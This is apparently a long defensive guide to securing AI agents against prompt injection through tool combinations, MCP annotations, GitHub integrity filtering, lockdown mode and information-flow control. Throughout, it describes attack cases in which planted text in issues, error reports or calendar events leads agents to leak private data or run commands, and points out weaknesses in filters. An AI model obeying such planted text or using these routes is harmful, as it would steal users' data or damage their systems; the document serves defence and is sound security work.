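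The organisation may not always get the model it chose. When Fable 5.2 blocks a high-risk cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5. Teams also switch to cheaper models, sometimes without telling whoever approved the integration. When the model changes, reviewers have to judge again whether it is safe enough, but their record of which sources outsiders can write to is still useful.

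Server definitions in a stranger's `.mcp.json` and old repairs in a genuine incident report can cause harm without a model following planted instructions. A stranger can also plant a false fact. If a fake error report identifies the wrong component as the cause, an agent following the developer's request may remove a component that works.

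## Classifying tools by what they can do together

An agent that follows a planted command or believes a false report can still do only what its tools allow. Five capabilities matter most when some of the text the agent reads comes from strangers.

| Capability | Example | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside content | Reading an error queue | A way to reach the model |
| Reads private data | Looking up a customer | Something worth stealing |
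| Sends data out | Sending an email | A way to collect what the agent read |
| Changes state | Editing a file or a domain setting | Damage now, or a change that takes effect later |
| Runs commands | Using a shell | Whatever the machine allows |

Many tools have more than one capability, and reviewers can easily overlook the ability to send data out. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can pass on stolen information, even if it only loads an image. The agent can write the stolen data into the address it requests. A tool for reading web pages therefore brings in outside content and can also send data out.

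### Why the session is the unit of risk

If c(t) is the set of capabilities that tool t has, an agent with tools t_1 to t_n has the capabilities

C = c(t_1) ∪ c(t_2) ∪ … ∪ c(t_n)

An attacker has a complete route when the agent's tools together provide every capability the attack needs. Adding a tool never removes a route and may complete a new one, so approval for a set of four tools doesn't cover adding a fifth.

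The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a case in which researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, and an agent read them through a calendar server. The agent also had a tool that ran code on the local machine, which the planted instructions could direct it to use. A reviewer who looked only at the calendar server would have seen a program that reads appointments. The maintainers conclude that risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely combine tools from several servers.

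Disconnecting the calendar server halfway through the session wouldn't remove the risk, because the event's text would still be in the model's context.

Only the host can respond to this as it happens. Under the July specification, a Model Context Protocol server must not change its list of tools because of earlier requests on a connection. An email server therefore can't withdraw its sending tool after the agent has read a stranger's message. But it may offer fewer tools to a user with narrower permissions, so an organisation can exclude the sending tool from the start by issuing a restricted login.

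### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data, and called them the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data"

A single integration can expose an agent to untrusted content, give it access to private data, and let it send that data out. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes an attack by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner on GitHub's official MCP server. They filed an issue in a public project asking for more information about the project's author. When the user told Claude to look at the issues, the agent read the user's private projects and opened a public pull request that revealed those projects' names. A pull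 request is easy to overlook as a way to send data out, but anyone can read one on a public project.

Vendors usually fix such attacks by closing the outgoing channel. Willison warns that they can't do this for users who combine tools themselves, since no vendor controls the whole set. Those users have to avoid the dangerous combination on their own.

The trifecta covers only theft. Running an attacker's command takes fewer capabilities.

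| Harm | Capabilities the session needs |
|---|---|
| Theft of data | Outside content, private data, sending data out |
| Command execution | Outside content, running commands |
| Damage to a system | Outside content, changing state |

In the Sentry attack, for example, the agent had no separate tool for reading secrets or sending them out, but its shell could do both. Command execution often leads to theft for this reason, but a reviewer who looks only for the trifecta may not recognise that a shell provides two of its three parts.

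### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harmful actions. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent "must satisfy no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

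When a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context, Meta doesn't allow the agent to work autonomously. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

Meta illustrates the permitted pairs with three imaginary agents.

| Pair | Agent | How the developer limits the remaining property |
|---|---|---|
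| A and B | Travel assistant | A person confirms bookings and payments, and the agent can't visit web addresses it constructed itself |
| A and C | Web research assistant | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins and little private information |
| B and C | Internal coding agent | A filter admits sources according to who wrote them |

The coding agent is safe only if the filter identifies authors correctly, but a copied message or a bot's account can hide the real author.

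Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then turn off outside communication before it opens internal systems. This protects private data as long as communication stays off. But the web pages remain in the agent's context, and property C includes changing state as well as communicating. An agent that can still edit those internal systems has all three properties, so the developer has to remove its write access too.

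The rule assumes that nobody can yet filter out planted text reliably. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) covers Meta's rule alongside supporting evidence from a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team attacked 12 published defences, adjusting the attacks as they went, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports for most of the defences gave attackers' success rates as near zero. The best models have become far better at resisting planted text since those results in October 2025, but Meta's rule is meant for agents where a single failure could do serious harm.

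### A shell with nothing to steal

Suppose an agent reads bug reports from the public and tries to reproduce each bug in a shell. The shell runs on a machine that has internet access but holds no passwords, keys or private files.

The trifecta doesn't apply, since the agent has no private data to steal. But a stranger's bug report could still lead the agent to run the stranger's program, which could attack other computers, reach services on the company's network, or wait on the machine until somebody logs in with a password.

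The Rule of Two is harder to apply. The agent reads untrusted reports (A) and can change state and communicate (C). If property B covered only private data, the agent would have two properties and could run unsupervised. Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison objected that its diagram labelled the overlap of A and C "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without any private data.

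Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes any sensitive system. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but it can't access systems that matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

With that clarification, the answer depends on the machine. A developer's laptop on the company network is a sensitive system even if it holds no secrets, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A disposable machine that can't reach anything important lacks B, and the agent may run there unsupervised. A reviewer therefore has to check what a program on the machine could reach, as well as whether the machine holds secrets.

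Even the disposable machine could be used to attack strangers over the internet. Ayzenberg's test doesn't cover this because it concerns the user's own security. A simpler rule is to require isolation or approval for every session that combines outside content with a shell, whether or not there is anything to steal, and to restrict the machine's outgoing connections.

Approval is the weaker of those two protections because many users have turned the prompts off. According to Anthropic's usage figures, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve every action automatically.

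### How common the pieces are

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) looked for the components of data theft in 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, collected from two public directories and an open-source list. The paper defined one class of tool for each step of a theft.

| Class | What the tool can do | Tools confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Fetch text that an attacker could have written | 487 |
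| Privacy access | Read sensitive files or a user's own data | 406 |
| Network access | Send or publish text to an outside destination | 190 |

They assigned tools to these classes as follows:

1. A language model read the descriptions and input schemas of all the tools on a server and proposed classes for each tool.
2. Three reviewers checked the proposals and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.
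3. The team connected the flagged tools to the code editor Cursor and told its agent to use each one by name. Where possible, they supplied dummy secrets and marked text so that they could see what the tool retrieved or sent.
4. A language model read the logs, and three reviewers checked its conclusions.

The last stage confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%). Zhao and colleagues call these tools exploitable, but they aren't necessarily faulty. An ordinary file-reading tool counts because an attacker could use it as one step of a theft.

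Only nine servers had tools from more than one class, and two had all three. An organisation that checked servers one at a time for a complete theft route would therefore approve nearly all of them. But based on the published counts, three servers picked at random would together complete the route about 1% of the time, and ten would do so about 21% of the time. People don't pick servers at random, but the calculation shows how quickly the risk can grow as a user adds integrations that each look acceptable.

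The census can't show how many deployed agents are exposed, because it counted what developers had published, not what anyone had installed together. Of the 370 servers, 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, but stars suggest developer interest and are a poor measure of use.

The 8.7% is also probably too low as a share of tools with these capabilities. The team couldn't confirm tools it couldn't run, and about 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, while others needed complex software around them. If every flagged tool had the capability reviewers assigned to it, the share would be 46%. The census also left out servers that weren't packaged to run with either of two common launch commands.

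For coding assistants, the larger gap is that the census did not cover the host's built-in tools or treat command execution as a separate class. An assistant with its own shell can already run commands, so adding any of the 128 servers with an external ingestion tool would complete a route to command execution. Zhao and colleagues describe such attacks but leave them to future work.

To test whether complete theft routes work, the researchers built ten chains of three tools, planted instructions on a web page or in an email, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but the attack worked in only 36 of the 100 runs. The chain that always failed combined three tools with little in common: a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers think that agents follow a planted sequence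 more readily when its steps seem related.

They also tried one chain on several models in five applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 70 to 75% of attempts. A complete set of tools thus makes data theft possible, but how often it happens depends largely on the model.

### What MCP's hints tell the host

Zhao and colleagues had to work out each tool's capabilities from its description and behaviour. MCP lets a server declare some of these capabilities through tool annotations, which include four yes-or-no hints.

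| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True |

By default, a tool with no annotations counts as one that may change things, destroy them, cause further effects if repeated and interact with external entities. This is cautious, but it gives an unannotated calculator the same classification as a shell. Many servers provide no annotations, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

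The first three hints mainly help the host decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. `openWorldHint` also matters after the call, because it concerns what the output might contain. The maintainers recommend treating whatever counts as external for the tool as a possible source of untrusted content. But because the hint describes the whole tool, the host can't use it to tell whether a particular result contains outside text.

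`openWorldHint` combines two capabilities that a reviewer needs to keep apart. A tool that reads public bug reports and one that sends email both interact with outsiders, but an attacker could use the first to get malicious instructions to the agent and the second to get data out. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a possible `egressHint` that would mark tools that can send data outside the system. None of the existing hints identifies tools that can access private data or run commands.

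`readOnlyHint` can be misleading even when it is accurate. Looking up a customer and fetching a web page both leave the tool's environment unchanged. The maintainers say that a host can, for example, skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool. If a host did this for both tools, an agent could read a planted instruction, look up a customer and fetch a web address containing the record without asking anyone.

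Blocking every tool that writes can still help. GitHub's server has a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users enable. The mode would have stopped the attack by Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, because the agent could not have opened the pull request.

### Is an untrusted hint worth anything?

A server can claim that a tool is read-only and then use it to delete files. When the maintainers first discussed the hints, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust.

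Hosmer's position is right for the four existing hints. Their defaults already assume the worst, so a server that changes one can only make its tool look safer. That reassurance is worthless if the server isn't trusted. A hint that marked a tool as dangerous would be different, because a false warning would do little more than show the user an unnecessary prompt.

With planted text, however, the server is often honest and only the text's author is hostile. Sentry could truthfully declare that its errors come from outside, and a host could then restrict the shell for the rest of the session. This hint would be useful because the attacker who writes the error report can't control the hint.

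The host would still need something stronger than the hint to enforce the restriction. The maintainers distinguish a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which has to hold for the system to be safe. They recommend network controls or a sandbox if an organisation needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. A host can use a hint to decide when to block the network, but the block has to work even if the agent tries to get around it.

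An organisation that runs both the server and the host could add its own marks for private data and command execution without waiting for better standard hints. MCP lets servers attach custom fields to a tool under `_meta`, though other companies' hosts wouldn't recognise the organisation's marks.

### Labels on individual results

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, the draft proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations. According to a summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, it would add these fields to results:

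- `sensitiveHint` and `privateHint`, for data that needs protection
- `openWorldHint`, for content from outside
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack
- `attribution`, for where the content came from

A server could label each item separately when a result is mixed. If a search returned one issue by a maintainer and another by a stranger, only the stranger's would need the outside label.

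The proposal also includes rules for combining labels as the agent reads more. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. A yes-or-no label becomes true for the session once it is true for any item, and attributions accumulate. If an agent had read both issues, its session would therefore be labeled as containing outside content, even if the agent quoted only the maintainer. Requests would carry labels too, so a server could detect that a call came from such a session.

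SEP-1913 would give hosts much better information, but servers would still declare the labels themselves, and even a trustworthy server may not detect that a user pasted a message from a stranger's email.

The proposal still isn't part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July specification, doesn't include it. Morrow and Reichel lead the MCP interest group on annotations, but that group can only recommend changes. For now, organisations have to identify dangerous combinations of tools themselves, because they can't expect an ordinary host to receive or interpret these labels.

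### Finding the routes through five tools

Suppose a developer's agent has the following tools.

| Tool | Capability |
|---|---|
| Read the error queue | Brings in outside content |
| Look up a customer | Reads private data |
| Send an email | Sends data out |
| Edit project files | Changes state |
| Run the project's tests | Runs one fixed command |

Staff write all the customer records, so the error queue is the only source of outside text. The tests run on the developer's machine, which has internet access. A person reviews the agent's edits before anyone else uses them.

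In one easily found route to theft, a planted error leads the agent to look up customers and email their records to the attacker.

Command execution is less obvious because the test tool always runs the same command, which the attacker can't replace. But that command runs the project's files, which the agent can edit. A planted error could lead the agent to add the attacker's code to a file and then run the tests. Protecting only the test files wouldn't prevent this, since tests also run the code they are testing.

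The same pair of tools also makes theft possible without the email tool. The agent could copy a customer's record into a project file, along with code that sends the record to the attacker when the tests run.

Five tools can be present or absent in 32 combinations. The 16 without the error queue give an outsider no way in. Of the other 16, these seven complete at least one route:

| Tools present with the error queue | Theft of customer records | Command execution |
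|---|---|---|
| Customers, email | Yes | No |
| Customers, email, editing | Yes | No |
| Customers, email, tests | Yes | No |
| Editing, tests | No | Yes |
| Editing, tests, email | No | Yes |
| Editing, tests, customers | Yes | Yes |
| All four | Yes | Yes |

Removing only the email tool from the full set would leave both kinds of harm possible, because the tests could still send the records. Removing only the test tool would prevent command execution but still allow theft by email. Removing both tools or disconnecting the error queue would prevent both harms, but either change would make the agent much less useful for fixing errors.

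A check based only on the capability marks would miss two of the results in this table. It would not show that an agent with the customers, editing and tests tools can send data out. It would also give the fixed test command the same rating, dangerous or harmless, whether or not the agent has the editing tool. A reviewer therefore has to determine what each command runs and whether the agent can change it. If the agent can choose the code that runs, the pair of tools counts as a shell, with all the file and network access the machine allows.

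The developer might instead divide the tools between two sessions, with the error queue and editing in one and the tests in the other. Neither session has a complete route on its own. But if they share a project folder, the second session, despite its fresh context, will run whatever the first one wrote unless somebody reviews the edits in between.

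## Ranking content by who could have written it

Disconnecting an error queue from an agent keeps out text from colleagues as well as strangers. An integrity level ranks how far the agent may rely on an item, based on who could have written or approved it. If each item has one, the host can remove the low-ranked items and pass on the rest.

### Integrity and sensitivity

Integrity levels come from military computing. K. J. Biba set them out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for a US Air Force project to build a computer that people with different security clearances could share. Existing rules covered who could read secret information, and Biba added rules for who could change it.

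In Biba's scheme, a file's security level depends on how much damage its disclosure could do, and its integrity level depends on how much damage sabotage could do. His example is a database of transport routes between US states, which many ordinary programs use and military logistics would depend on in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it but hardly anyone should be able to change it, and a single level can't express both requirements.

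Biba's security level corresponds to sensitivity, meaning how much harm would follow if content reached the wrong reader. Integrity and sensitivity vary independently.

| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | A public release note | A payroll table that only the finance team can edit |
| **Low integrity** | A stranger's comment on a public project | A customer's confidential complaint |

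A customer complaint could contain planted instructions, since the customer chose every word of it. It can still look reliable because the company has to keep it secret and stores it in an internal system behind access controls. The sensitivity of content should limit where an agent may send it, and its integrity should limit what it may lead the agent to do.

Biba thought it impractical to grade a person's trustworthiness separately for disclosure and sabotage, because someone who can keep a secret is unlikely to tamper with data. That is reasonable for staff with security clearances, but not for customers, who know the secrets in their own complaints without having been vetted.

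The best-known of Biba's policies is strict integrity. If il(x) is the integrity level of x, a program s may

- read a file o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- change a file o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

Suppose a program reads one file and then writes to another. Under these rules, the program's level can be no higher than the first file's, and the second file's level can be no higher than the program's. Information therefore can't move from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs handle it.

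Biba stated that this guarantee holds only if somebody assigns the levels properly. The policy also makes many files unreadable to a given program. Both problems also arise when the program is an AI agent.

The Air Force could give a file a high level and then stop unreliable people from writing to it. But a company with a public support form can't choose who writes to it, so it has to infer each item's level from what it knows about the item's origin.

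### By channel or by author

One way to infer the level is from the channel through which the text arrived. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, puts five channels in this order, from least to most trusted:

tool descriptions < untrusted tool results < trusted tool results < user input < system instructions

Data that combines several channels gets the lowest rank among them. By default, Chinaei's software blocks any tool call that depends on data ranked below a trusted tool result. Tool descriptions rank last because a hostile server can put instructions in them.

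A host can always identify the channel it is reading from, so this ranking works even for sources that don't record authors. But whoever sets up a tool has to give all its results the same trust level. A ticket search can return both strangers' tickets and staff replies, so marking it as trusted ranks the strangers' tickets too high, and marking it as untrusted ranks the staff replies too low.

Chinaei allows exceptions for individual fields. For example, a contact's name can be trusted while the email address is not, so that the agent can't send mail to an address an outsider supplied. An exception would also let an issue's number have a different rank from its body. But the exception applies to the field wherever it appears, so the body of a maintainer's issue would still have the same rank as the body of a stranger's.

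The alternative is to rank each item by its author. The two methods make different mistakes.

| Content | Rank by channel | Rank by author |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's issue | Same as a stranger's | High |
| A stranger's issue | Same as a maintainer's | Low |
| A stranger's email that the user pastes into a request | High, as user input | High, if the user counts as its author |
| A stranger's error log that a maintainer quotes in an issue | Depends on the tool | High |
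| The description of a tool that the company wrote | Lowest | High |

Ranking by author and ranking by channel can both give copied text too high a rank, because neither method records where the text was copied from. Ranking by author also requires a source that identifies its authors. An issue tracker does this through user accounts, but anyone with the public key can send Sentry an error report without an account. The only safe choice for such an error queue is to give every report the lowest rank, which amounts to ranking by channel. An organisation will probably need both methods.

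### GitHub's five levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents automatically on a software project, for instance whenever somebody opens an issue. Its integrity filtering is a detailed example of ranking content by author. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, explains in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter considers the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has vetted the item. It ignores the item's wording, which attackers can keep changing.

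GitHub defines these levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits in the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from the project's own branches; everything in a private project; items by trusted bots and listed users |
| `unapproved` | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
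| `none` | Everything else, including items by people with no link to the project |
| `blocked` | Items by anyone on the project's blocked list |

A maintainer sets a minimum level for each workflow, and the agent receives only items at that level or above. The agent never receives blocked items, even if the minimum is `none`.

On public projects, the minimum defaults to `approved`. Private and internal projects have no filter by default. Setting the minimum to `approved` on a private project would change little, because everything in it already counts as approved.

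Two components do the work. The guard understands GitHub. It reads the details that accompany each item, such as the author's association with the project, and gives the item an integrity label, which is a set of tags. (GitHub also uses the word "label" for the tags that people attach to issues, such as "bug". These are issue labels.) The reference monitor then compares the item's tags with those the agent requires. If M is the set that the agent requires and I is the item's set, the monitor lets the item through when

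M ⊆ I

This reproduces the ranking only if a merged item carries the tags of the lower levels as well as its own. The comparison then has the same effect as Biba's rule for reading.

The monitor treats the tags as arbitrary strings, so GitHub could add another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. This makes the monitor easy to reuse and check, but it also means the monitor can't correct the guard. If the guard labels a hostile issue `approved`, the monitor will always let it through.

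The underlying security model, decentralized information flow control (DIFC), has similar rules for secrecy. When GitHub Next described the system, the system tracked secrecy but didn't yet enforce these rules, so the filter couldn't stop an agent from copying private text to a public page. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack of this kind that Noma Security disclosed in July. In GitLost, a public issue steered a workflow that could read private projects and post public comments. Aident advises maintainers to limit which projects a workflow can read, as well as set a minimum integrity level.

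### Running four items through the rules

The guard first gives an item a base level from the table above. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is `none`.
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is the higher of the base level and `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is the higher of the base level and `approved`.
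5. Otherwise, the base level stands.

Maintainers choose which issue labels mark approval and refusal. Suppose a public project uses `agent-approved` for approval and `needs-security-review` for refusal, and keeps the default minimum of `approved`.

| Item | Base level | Rule | Final level | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report | `none` | 5 | `none` | No |
| A stranger's bug report that a maintainer has marked `agent-approved` | `none` | 4 | `approved` | Yes |
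| A collaborator's issue that has both issue labels | `approved` | 2 | `none` | No |
| A merged pull request whose author the team later blocked | `merged` | 1 | `blocked` | No |

The two bug reports could be identical, since only the maintainer's decision distinguishes them. The approved report would still be hidden from a workflow with a minimum of `merged`, because an issue label can't raise an item to that level. Blocking the pull request's author hides the request from the agent but leaves their code in the main branch.

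Projects can also let maintainers change an item's level with emoji reactions. GitHub Next lists these after approval labels in its rules. An endorsing reaction raises the item to `approved`, and a disapproving one lowers it to `none` by default, even if another maintainer has endorsed it.

That list leaves out refusal labels, and the order in GitHub's reference documentation leaves out reactions, so neither covers an issue that has both a refusal label and a maintainer's thumbs-up. A team that uses both features should test this case before relying on a refusal label to keep something from an agent.

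Some workflows fetch GitHub content in preparatory steps before the agent starts. A separate filter covers those steps, and it applies the minimum level but not the blocked list or the issue labels. If a preparatory step saved the project's issues to a file for the agent, the file could include the collaborator's refused issue.

### What has the endorser checked?

An endorsement is a deliberate act by a trusted party that raises an item's integrity level. GitHub's system recognises three such acts, which involve very different amounts of checking: merging a pull request, adding an approval label and leaving a reaction.

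Maintainers usually review code before merging it, and changing a commit's contents afterwards creates a different commit. But the `merged` level also applies to the pull request itself, including its description, which the author writes and can still edit after the merge. A maintainer may have studied the code and only glanced at the description.

An approval label can mean whatever the team decides. GitHub Next's sample configuration accepts both `agent-approved` and `triaged`, but in many projects "triaged" only means that somebody has sorted the issue. A volunteer sorting issues could therefore approve a stranger's text for an agent without knowing that the project uses one.

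Reactions take even less thought. When a project turns the feature on, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator counts as an endorsement by default. This helps a moderator pick out useful comments in a long thread. But people also use a thumbs-up to agree with a suggestion or to show that they have the same bug, and may not expect it to affect security.

Another weakness of issue labels and reactions is that they belong to the item, not to a particular version of its text. A stranger could file a harmless bug report, wait for a maintainer to approve it, and then edit in the instructions. None of GitHub's published rules check whether the text has changed since the approval. Mindgard recommended a fix for approved server definitions that would also work here, which is to store a hash of the approved text and cancel the approval if the hash changes.

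The endorser and the agent may also see different text. A web page can hide characters and formatting that remain in the source, and the agent reads the source. To reduce this difference, GitHub's MCP server removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks before the text reaches the model.

Maintainers who approve a bug report can usually vouch that it looks genuine and belongs in the project, but few will have read it closely enough to know whether it is safe for an agent with shell access to read.

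### When the author is not the source

GitHub treats everything in a private project as approved because outsiders normally can't write there. This assumption fails when a bot copies customers' messages into a private tracker. The messages would count as approved, and by default no filter would apply anyway. Raising the minimum to `merged` would hide the messages, but it would also hide every issue that staff wrote.

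A better solution is to use refusal labels. The team can have the bot attach one to each message it copies, which lowers the message to `none` and leaves staff issues at `approved`. The team must also set a minimum level, since a private project doesn't have one by default. The bot should attach the label when it creates the issue, because otherwise an agent could read the message before the bot labels it.

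Trusted bots cause a similar problem on public projects. GitHub recognises several automatically, including Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages. Dependabot's pull requests often include a package's release notes, so the package's publisher chose part of the text, but the guard checks only that a trusted bot posted it.

The list also includes the github-actions account, which many automations post through. One project might use it to announce test results and another to republish messages from a web form. If an agent reads a stranger's issue and then posts through this account, its comment also starts out as approved, although the stranger may have influenced every sentence.

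Stolen accounts are harder to deal with, because GitHub can't tell that the recorded author didn't write the content. GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will mark the attacker's comments as approved. *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on Biba's model, explains that some trust in people is unavoidable because anyone who can write can introduce false information without reading anything, whereas leaking a secret requires reading it first. Limiting what a maintainer's account can read therefore doesn't make its comments safer.

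The attacker could also use the account to endorse other people's issues. Once the team notices, it can add the account to a blocked list that covers all the organisation's workflows, but the block only applies to items the account wrote. A stranger's issue that the attacker marked `agent-approved` would keep its level, so the team has to find and remove those endorsements separately.

When hostile text gets through, GitHub relies on other protections to limit the damage, and none of them depends on the integrity level being right. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a firewall that restricts the agent's network access and a stage that vets the agent's changes before they take effect. The system also keeps secrets away from the agent.

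### The cost of hiding strangers' issues

Open-source projects have issue trackers partly so that strangers can report bugs. An agent can't sort those reports if the filter removes them, and GitHub's default minimum removes them.

The team that develops GitHub Agentic Workflows uses the software on its own project and publishes automated reports of what the filter removes. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) covers the week to 1 April. The filter removed content 439 times in 13 runs, 341 of them from the tool that lists issues. According to the report, the people whose content was filtered weren't necessarily behaving badly, and triage workflows kept failing to read their issues.

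An earlier report from GitHub counted 1,543 events in 52 runs in the week to 19 March, almost all of them on the last day. It suggested loosening the filter for triage workflows. The totals for the two weeks differ, but both weeks averaged roughly 30 events per run. By mid-May the weekly total had fallen to 23, according to GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026). Lower minimum levels, fewer runs or fewer outside issues could each explain the fall.

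The system records an event each time it removes an item from a result, so one harmless issue that ten runs try to list counts ten times. These figures therefore don't show how many attacks the filter stopped, and they are better evidence of how much it disrupts the runs than of how much it protects them.

When a filter removes content written by strangers, the agent receives a shorter list with no notice that anything is missing. If a maintainer asks how many people have reported a crash, the agent may confidently answer "two" when strangers filed another forty reports. The maintainer can find the removed reports in the log, but only if they think to look.

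GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, proposes dividing the work between agents. A triage agent called Repo Assist reads incoming issues with a lower minimum, `unapproved`, and may take only minor actions, such as adding issue labels and comments. Agents that change code keep a minimum of `approved` or `merged`. If a planted instruction gets Repo Assist to try to open a pull request, the system will reject the attempt because the workflow's settings don't permit it.

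This division is sensible, but the guide describes Repo Assist as seeing all incoming content, and a minimum of `unapproved` still hides content written by people with no link to the project. That probably includes many ordinary users who report bugs but have never contributed code. To read their reports, the agent needs a minimum of `none`. GitHub uses that setting for its own project's moderation workflow, where the guard runs but removes nothing.

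The other problem is that adding a label to an issue can endorse it. If Repo Assist can add `agent-approved`, a planted instruction could lead it to approve the issue that contains the instruction. An agent that changes code would then receive the issue as approved. GitHub sets a minimum rank for people whose reactions count, but its rule for approval labels depends only on whether the label is present.

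Chinaei leaves open the problem of how to raise trust safely, but argues that whatever raises it must be outside the language model and resistant to manipulation. Maintainers can follow that principle by letting only people add approval labels and excluding those labels from the ones Repo Assist may add. The agent can still recommend an issue for approval in a comment.

With the minimum at `none`, the filter gives the triage agent almost no protection. Safety then depends on limiting the agent's actions tightly enough that it can do little harm if misled.

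### Lockdown mode

The filter described so far is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub's MCP server, which other hosts can use, has a simpler option called lockdown mode. It divides authors into those with push access (permission to change the project's code directly) and everyone else.

When a public project is in lockdown mode, requesting an issue or pull request returns an error if the person who opened it lacks push access. A request for comments or reviews returns only those written by people with push access. Lockdown mode has no intermediate trust levels or approval labels, so a stranger's bug report would stay hidden even if a maintainer marked it `agent-approved`. Lockdown mode doesn't affect private projects. GitHub advises maintainers to turn it off for workflows that need to read everyone's contributions, such as issue triage and spam detection.

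Even this simple division has been difficult to implement. The server originally checked whether an author had push access by querying the project's list of collaborators. dsyme reported in *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens* that the access tokens common in automated workflows didn't have permission to read that list. With those tokens, the server hid all content on public projects, including the maintainers' own.

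In April, *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026) replaced the query with a request for the individual author's permission level. It also added the github-actions account to the server's trusted bots, which brings in the same risk of copied text. The server still hid content whenever a check failed, so according to kerobbi, the fix didn't change who counted as trusted.

The security company Aikido rates versions up to 1.0.2 as high risk and warns that faulty logic in the old check could have let malicious users get past the filter. Aikido gives no example of this, and the fault that dsyme reported had the opposite effect of hiding too much. Teams have good reason to upgrade whichever account is right.

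A second flaw affected servers shared by several people. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), the server kept using the first user's credentials to check permissions for everyone who connected later. Docker Scout's *CVE 2026 48529* adds that it also kept using the first user's name in a check meant to let people read their own posts. The first user's posts could therefore count as safe for everyone, even if that user had no push access. Version 1.1.2 fixed the flaw in June.

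Lockdown mode can hide more than its description suggests. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test in August by a developer on a public project where they weren't a collaborator. The server blocked a stranger's issue, as expected, but it also blocked one whose author appeared to have push access. In both cases, the developer's token wasn't allowed to look up the author's permissions. Lockdown mode is therefore of little use when someone wants an agent to read another team's project, where they are least likely to know which authors to trust.

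## Tracking labels after the agent has read the content

A filter such as GitHub's works before the agent reads anything. Once the filter lets a stranger's issue through, the agent may summarise the issue, copy part of it into a file or build a command from it, and the new text doesn't show where it came from. Information-flow control copies the issue's label to whatever the agent makes from the issue, so the host can check that label just before a tool runs.

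### Denning's rule

The method goes back to *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). Denning wanted to stop programs from passing secrets, even indirectly, to people without clearance. Ordinary access controls don't prevent this because they decide who may open a file but don't track its contents afterwards.

Denning gives every file, variable and user a security class. The relation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and the operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from a_1 to a_n and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

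class(a_1) ⊕ … ⊕ class(a_n) → class(b)

The result of ⊕ has to be the lowest class that all the inputs may flow into. If a program were allowed to store a + b in a file but not a itself, it could set b to zero and store a anyway. Classes that combine in this way form a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a lowest class above them and a highest class below them. Denning also showed that if every step is secure, any sequence of steps is too, so software can check one step at a time.

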